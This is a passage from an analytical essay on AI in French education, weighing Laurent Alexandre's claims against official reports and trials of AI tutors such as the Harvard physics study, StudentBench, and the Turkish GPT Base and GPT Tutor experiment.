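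Official bodies do share the book's view that one degree at 22 cannot last a whole career. The CESE (2026), an assembly of employers, unions and associations that advises the government, wants to stop people's first diploma from fixing their place for life. It proposes turning companies into places where employees go on learning. Many people already go on learning, as Alexandre advises, but they still want a certificate for it. Of those who left education in 2017, one in five earned a new diploma or professional qualification within six years, according to Céreq (2026), the state's research centre on training and employment, and it often helped them into work.

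### How prepared the schools are

Alexandre's charge that French education is not ready for AI is stronger than his case against degrees. In October 2024, the senators Bruyen and Fialaire (2024) reported in *L'IA et l'avenir du service public* that pupils used generative AI heavily and their teachers still very little. They asked for clear rules, more training and independent evaluation of the tools. They were hopeful about software that adapts exercises to each pupil, such as MIA Seconde, a French and mathematics program that the ministry had announced it would extend to all *lycées*. They quote Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, as saying that AI lets a teacher treat a class of 25 like a class of 12. That would achieve the same effect as Blanquer's halving of class sizes without the extra teachers, though Mensch has an obvious financial interest in schools using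 AI.

The ministry issued its rules for AI in education, a "cadre d'usage", in June 2025. The national council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, calls them among the most complete in the world and says they clearly aim to encourage teachers to use AI openly. They came two years and seven months after ChatGPT, which is a long time for a pupil but faster than the Éducation nationale responded to calculators. Scientific pocket calculators appeared in the early 1970s, but France did not allow them in examinations until 1986, and the official texts did not reflect what teachers were doing until 1999.

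The rules have changed little in classrooms, according to the council's own 2026 report on primary and secondary schools. Its main finding is that AI use in French schools is mostly hidden, which it describes with the carefully chosen word "clandestinité". Nine in ten pupils in *seconde*, at about 15, had used generative AI for homework by 2024. They rarely tell their teachers, who often do not know how much of the work is the pupil's own. Parents feel helpless.

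Teachers also hide their use of AI, which makes it hard to measure. In an international OECD survey in 2024, 14% of French teachers said they had used AI in their work, against an average of 41%. Yet when the education inspectorate questioned 5,000 teachers that December, 91% of those who replied said they already used it. Teachers who use AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true figure may be well below 91%. Even in this group, only 3% used AI with pupils regularly and 16% occasionally.

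The training figures support Alexandre more clearly. Only 9% of French teachers had received professional training on AI in the previous year, against an OECD average of 38%, and 79% thought they lacked the knowledge to use it in their teaching. The council concludes that the French school system has done less than almost any other in the world to help its teachers with AI, and sees no sign of improvement since. Half of US school districts now train their teachers in AI, twice as many as a year earlier.

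The council makes eleven recommendations. The most important is a national training programme for teachers. Pupils would learn about AI from primary school, under a charter on its use, and schools would change how they teach and assess. The council wants more attention to mental health and to the risk that pupils stop thinking for themselves. It also wants a conference of experts to agree on age limits. It proposes an official label for "Socratic" programs, which guide pupils with questions instead of giving answers, and an evaluation of every AI tool that pupils use. Teachers would get a national catalogue of French or European tools and encouragement to run their own experiments. The state would clarify who pays.

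Alexandre would have agreed with much of this in 2019. The council complains, as he did, that French education has not equipped itself to base policy on evidence, and it wants schools to learn from experiments. It also agrees that keeping AI out would be a strategic mistake. But it would leave teachers in charge of how pupils use AI, whereas by 2023 Alexandre expected neuroscientists to replace them. It would also keep AI out of some lessons so that pupils can first master the basics without it. And it disputes that machine intelligence is free, arguing that good educational programs cost money and that it is dangerous for schools to settle for a free chatbot.

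### Universities and the next reform

Alexandre has since gone back to demanding reform. In November 2026 he was promoting another co-written book, *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"), in an interview with Colombain (2026), *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*. In the fuller version, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he complained that university leaders discuss the future of French universities without mentioning AI. He called this lack of preparation catastrophic and said that France must rethink its courses so that young people learn to work with AI, whereas a year earlier he had been telling them to go elsewhere.

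He was exaggerating only slightly. Two months before, a national conference on universities and research had met in Paris. According to Henriot's *Interdire l'IA à l'université n'est pas une politique, c'est un aveu d'impuissance*, AI was only one of its twelve themes and accounted for two of about fifty contributions. One proposed banning AI, the other dealt with the commercial use of research data, and neither discussed what happens in a classroom.

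Christian Henriot, a historian of China at Aix-Marseille University, is nearly as severe as Alexandre. He writes that the university as we have known it is ending, that its lectures do not suit the age of AI, and that the elite *grandes écoles* train students to memorise and to solve standard problems, which AI already does better. On this last point he is harsher than Babeau. But he wants to change how universities award degrees. French degrees now depend on hours of teaching, and Henriot would base them instead on what students can do in oral examinations and supervised work. He cites the University of Sydney, whose plan separates open assessments, where students may use AI to learn, from secure ones that certify their competence.

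This deals with hidden AI use better than detection software, which Henriot considers unreliable, but it would be expensive. More than 170,000 temporary lecturers teach a quarter of the hours in French higher education, and Henriot doubts that people in such insecure jobs can rebuild teaching methods without more money. Self-teaching and short online courses don't solve the problem, because employers still need some way to know what an applicant can do without help.

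The two men also disagree about what students should learn. Alexandre complained in November that nobody tells young people which jobs to prepare for. Henriot thinks preparing them for the jobs of tomorrow is a trap, because the future of work is the most uncertain part of the question. He would rather teach close reading, numeracy, argument and a sense of history. Alexandre's own claim that professional knowledge lasts only two years supports Henriot, because if it is true, no one can tell an 18-year-old which job to train for.

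## Whether AI tutors can replace teachers

Alexandre's advice to learn outside university works only if people can learn well without teachers, and he thinks they can. On 5 October 2025, while promoting the book, he said on the radio station Europe 1 that "le meilleur enseignant que j'ai eu, c'est ChatGPT" (the best teacher I have had is ChatGPT). François Félix quotes the remark in *(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative ?*, the Swiss essay that replies to it. Alexandre was speaking as an adult with several degrees who was in his sixties when ChatGPT came out, but the remark fits his earlier predictions for children. In 2017 he expected software to give each child the private tutor that no country could afford, and in 2023 he expected educators to lose their jobs to neuroscientists.

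Philippe Meirieu's lecture slides, *Nos enfants seront-ils éduqués par des machines ?*, reproduce an unattributed passage that makes the case more fully. According to the passage, collective teaching suited a time when knowledge was scarce and the teacher was the most cultivated person in the room. Because it could not adapt to individuals, it usually failed, and only a few pupils picked up even scraps of what the teacher knew. On this view, ChatGPT, Gemini or another AI will from now on always outdo the teacher, and pupils will carry full-time personal teachers of every subject in their pockets.

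Adaptation and availability are better reasons to think AI tutors could replace teachers than knowledge is, since any good library already contains more than a teacher knows. In an hour's lesson, a teacher with thirty pupils has two minutes for each, while a chatbot can spend the whole hour helping one child with fractions, and can do so again at ten in the evening. Sometimes the alternative to an AI tutor is no teacher at all. Carbonnet (2026) reports in *3 000 enseignants remplaçants* that in October 2026 the education minister, Édouard Geffray, announced an emergency plan to reassign 3,000 tenured staff to cover for absent teachers, and that senators doubted it was feasible.

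How far this makes teachers replaceable depends on which part of their work is being considered. Explaining physics to a willing 19-year-old student is very different from keeping an eight-year-old working, and schools also have purposes that physics tests don't measure.

### Students who want to learn

The best-known trial of an AI tutor took place in autumn 2023 in a Harvard physics course for life sciences students. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics there, divided 194 students into two groups for two lessons. One group studied the first lesson with the tutor while the other studied it in class, and they swapped for the second. The tutor ran on GPT-4, with detailed prompts the researchers had written for the lesson content. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that students learned more from the tutor, and Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored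 AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) suggests that they may have learned twice as much.

The trial compared the AI tutor with a class in which students worked through the material as a group with an instructor, a more demanding comparison than a lecture. But the trial covered only two lessons, and experienced teachers had prepared what the tutor taught. It shows that a machine can deliver a good teacher's lesson to one student at a time, which is less than Alexandre claims.

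A much larger study, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), removed most of that preparation. It gave general-purpose models two short prompts and left them to plan the lesson, write the exercises and teach. The 2,383 participants were mostly students aged 18 to 23, preparing for questions from the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate courses. Each took a test, spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors or with a human tutor on a video call, and then took a second test with new questions. A control group watched unrelated educational videos instead.

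AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. At the low end of that interval, AI tutors would still have delivered about two thirds of the benefit of human tutors. The result was clearer for mathematics than for the verbal questions, where the researchers could not establish that AI and human tutors were equivalent, and students with human tutors had the highest average.

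This is strong evidence for Alexandre, although Handshake AI, the company that carried out the study, works in the field. One weakness is that a few human tutors seem to have taught many of the sessions, since the comparison had only 1.59 degrees of freedom (a measure of how much independent information it contains) after allowing for students who shared a tutor. More importantly, the students had volunteered, and the researchers excluded sessions in which they made little effort, answered too fast or kept switching to other browser tabs. This is reasonable in a study of how well a tutor teaches, but it leaves out the students whom schools find hardest to teach.

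The cheapest AI tutor, Google's small model Gemma 4 31B, cost less than seven cents a session, while an hour with a human tutor cost $75. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that Gemma was 918 times cheaper per percentage point gained, but they count points that students would have gained without tutoring. Their prices imply that students gained about 15.6 points with a human tutor and 12.9 with Gemma, and the control group must have gained about 9. Subtracting those 9 points leaves about 6.6 for the human tutors and 4 for Gemma. Gemma was therefore noticeably less effective, even though it passed the researchers' equivalence test, which allowed a difference of up to 4.09 points. It was still more than 600 times cheaper per point.

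*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better idea of the likely size of the benefit. In this trial, personalising an AI tutor by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the results of its choices, raised exam scores by 0.145 standard deviations. The tutor's teaching style, which the researchers also varied at random, made no detectable difference. The gain is almost the same as the 0.13 in mathematics from halving REP+ classes, which Alexandre called very weak for an enormous cost. By his standard, personalisation also has a very weak effect, but it costs far less than a second teacher.

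*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that giving university students access to AI while they studied raised their test scores by 0.21 standard deviations, about double the median effect in trials of educational programmes. But students without AI gained 1.02 standard deviations from the same study session, so most of the learning came from studying itself. The advantage from AI faded by a later session, and some of it may have come from cheating, because students with access to AI broke the rules of the first test more often. Students with AI scored higher but did not believe they knew more. People judge their own learning badly, which is a reason to give little weight to Alexandre's impression of who taught him best.

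Improvements in the models, which Alexandre might cite in reply, so far seem to matter less for teaching than for most other things. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because ordinary coursework rarely needed the better model. Both models are old now, but in the GRE study GPT-5.5 Pro cost twenty times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash for a similar gain. Alexandre assumes that a cleverer machine teaches better when he argues from ChatGPT's rising IQ. But once a tutor knows the subject, the student's effort and attention probably limit learning more than the tutor's intelligence does.

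### Children who cannot yet check the answers

Félix answered the Europe 1 remark by saying that Alexandre could judge ChatGPT's answers because he had gone to school first. In *Enseignement et IA*, a report for Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, Armand Doucet (2026) describes the same difficulty as the "dilemme du novice", in which the people who most need an AI's help are often the least able to notice when its answer is wrong or irrelevant.

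An experiment from 2024 supports them. Oudeyer (2025), an AI researcher at the French institute Inria, reports results from Rania Abdelghani's doctoral thesis, in which middle-school pupils solved six science exercises with ChatGPT or a similar program. They saw suitable and unsuitable questions to ask it and could use them. Nearly three quarters had used ChatGPT before, yet the pupils succeeded only 51% of the time. When the program gave a wrong or incomplete answer, only 8% of them rephrased the question or asked another. Today's models make fewer mistakes, and the same pupils would probably score better with them, but a child who doesn't ask a second question will still get little from an AI tutor.

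The argument from prior schooling is incomplete, though, because a child of seven cannot judge a human teacher's answers either. Parents trust the teacher because the state selects, trains and inspects teachers, and a state could in principle inspect tutoring programs too, as CIANum proposes with its official label. The argument also does not show that only a human can teach a child to check what a machine tells them, but it does show that Alexandre's success with an ordinary chatbot is not evidence that the same chatbot would work for a beginner.

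The most informative trial with school pupils took place in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 pupils in the ninth to eleventh grades of a large high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial had four ninety-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a test without help. One group practised with only books and notes. Another used GPT Base, a plain chat program running on GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers and included guidance from teachers.

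Pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those with books but scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The researchers said these pupils had used the program as a "crutch". Pupils with GPT Tutor, which gave hints, solved 127% more practice problems but did only as well on the test as those with books, even though a teacher had already explained the topic. A parent or inspector who saw only the practice results would have wrongly concluded that both programs helped pupils learn more.

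GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a tutor built on a newer model might do better. But GPT Base's problem was that it gave answers to pupils who just wanted to finish, and a more capable model would give them more answers. The results depend on how the program is designed and whether anyone makes pupils use it properly.

Félix relies on a different study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT released in June 2025. They asked 54 people aged 18 to 39 to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity. As Félix summarises it, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not accurately recall what they had written a few minutes earlier, against 10% of those who had worked alone. The ChatGPT users' brains also showed fewer active connections, 42 against 79. In a fourth session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and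 showed less engagement, while those who had started alone were given ChatGPT and became more active.

Félix concludes that handing work to AI early builds up a "cognitive debt", and he fears worse effects on young children. The study cannot support that much. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the fourth session, on which the idea of a lasting debt depends, and none of them was a child. People who let a machine write an essay will unsurprisingly think less while doing so and remember it badly. Above all, ChatGPT was used in this experiment to write essays rather than to tutor. The study is a fair warning about homework, and Félix's advice to bring AI in only after the pupil's own thinking is well under way is sensible whether or not the brain data are reliable.

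AI can help weaker pupils when adults restrict what it does. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI-supported mentoring helped disadvantaged pupils plan and manage their learning. Its rules forbade the program to supply answers and set out when to refer a problem to someone else. In English schools, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found short-term gains in written science answers for pupils who revised with an AI platform instead of in the usual way. That result is more tentative because the platform's maker, Medly, paid for the evaluation, the pupils' own teachers entered the marks, and some pupils dropped out.

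The evidence is thinnest for the youngest children, even though they would be affected most if AI replaced teachers. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites one study in which primary pupils using a specially designed version of ChatGPT improved at word problems. The paper also warns that an unsupervised chatbot is probably riskier at that age, because young children are still learning to notice what they don't understand.

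Alexandre himself complained to de Pape about universities that admit people who will not work hard. A university can reject such applicants, but a primary school has to teach every child who arrives, including those who would let the AI tutor do the exercise for them. None of the trials shows a program teaching all these children for a year without a teacher.

### What a class learns together

Meirieu, an honorary professor of education who wrote a 2024 book asking who still wants teachers, objects to dividing up the school's work. In *Avec l'intelligence artificielle, c'est le modèle politique de notre école*, he first sets out his opponents' reasoning. They think schools fail because they try to pass on knowledge and teach children to live together at the same time. In their view, instruction has to be individual to be efficient, so machines should provide it, while activity leaders look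 after sport, crafts, art and outings.

Meirieu replies that pupils do not acquire the same knowledge alone as in a class. In a class they have to explain what they think, respond to objections and make themselves understood by someone who sees the matter differently. This process makes the knowledge shared, and Meirieu thinks democratic argument depends on such shared knowledge. He traces the idea to Condorcet and to Ferdinand Buisson, a founder of the French republican school, who believed children went to school to learn together as well as to learn.

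Meirieu's argument concedes more about efficiency than he may intend. He calls the machines' efficiency "hypothétique", but he also writes that efficiency takes on quite another meaning once fraternity is the founding principle of school. His argument would therefore hold even if every child learned fractions faster from a program. That makes it hard to refute with test scores, but he then has to say how much more slowly children could acceptably learn in order to learn together. The Harvard trial makes that question somewhat more pressing, because its students learned more physics alone with an AI tutor than in a class built around working together. The trial did not measure whether they could argue with someone who disagreed.

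Meirieu's case also depends on what happens in classrooms. He wants cooperative teaching, in which each pupil's success depends on everyone else's contribution. A class that copies from the board in silence builds little in common, so replacing that lesson with an AI tutor would lose less than he fears. But AI can also weaken existing cooperation. In *Guidon connecté épisode 18*, a university teacher says that students in one course used to work in small groups and help each other, but that this year most of them sat apart, some wearing headphones, and pasted the exercises into ChatGPT or Gemini. This is only one teacher's account, but a trial that tests students individually would not detect such a change.

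The Alpha School, a private school in Austin, Texas, comes close to the division that Meirieu opposes. Its pupils study academic subjects with AI software for two hours a day and spend the rest of the day on projects with adult guides who are not teachers, according to Courrier international's *L'Alpha School à la conquête des États-Unis* (2025). One group of ten- to twelve-year-olds set up a mobile kitchen, which meant drawing up a budget and learning to cook eggs. Pupils therefore still have a social life at school, but they receive instruction alone. One twelve-year-old approved of not being held back by his classmates or the teacher's lesson, which is roughly what worries Meirieu.

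The school says its pupils do very well, and eleven of its first twelve graduates went on to university. But because it charges $40,000 a year, it attracts families whose children would probably have done well elsewhere, so these results cannot show how much the software helps. Pennsylvania's education department refused to approve an offshoot of the school, saying its model was untested. Four other states also turned the offshoot down, though Arizona accepted it. Alpha is also a poor example of saving money on staff, since its guides earn six-figure salaries. Their main task is to motivate the children, so even a school designed around AI has kept the part of a teacher's work that Alexandre valued in 2017, when he wrote that motivation depends on charisma.

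Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, objects in the same article that a school taught only by AI violates a basic principle of education, because children need relationships with other people. But in July 2025 her union joined OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic in a $23 million programme to train teachers to use AI. Education International takes a similar position. Doucet accepts that AI will transform education and wants it to amplify teachers' judgement rather than replace it, whereas the French union SNES-FSU had worried during its dispute over brain science that algorithms would take decisions away from teachers.

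Doucet bases part of his case on Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who studied the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with guidance. Doucet reads him as saying that only an attentive person can provide that guidance. The GRE study is evidence against this for young adults, who received similar guidance from typed chat and from a person on a video call. Nobody has made the same comparison with children on that scale. Unions have an interest in keeping teachers employed, and companies have an interest in selling AI tutors, but neither interest shows whether the tutors can replace teachers.

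Many people who reject replacing teachers with AI propose dividing the work between them. In Atlantico's *Voilà comment l'IA pourrait être une chance pour l'enseignement* (2025), Virginie Martin and Marcel Saucet expect AI to mark, analyse and prepare materials while the teacher listens, debates and puts things in context. But FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a spring 2025 trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of Turkish private schools, in which pupils' engagement fell when teachers relied on AI. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, thinks the teachers let AI produce homework, notes and lesson plans with hardly any work of their own. If he is right, they made the same mistake as the pupils who used GPT Base, and a teacher who leaves lesson preparation to AI may do the rest of the job less well.
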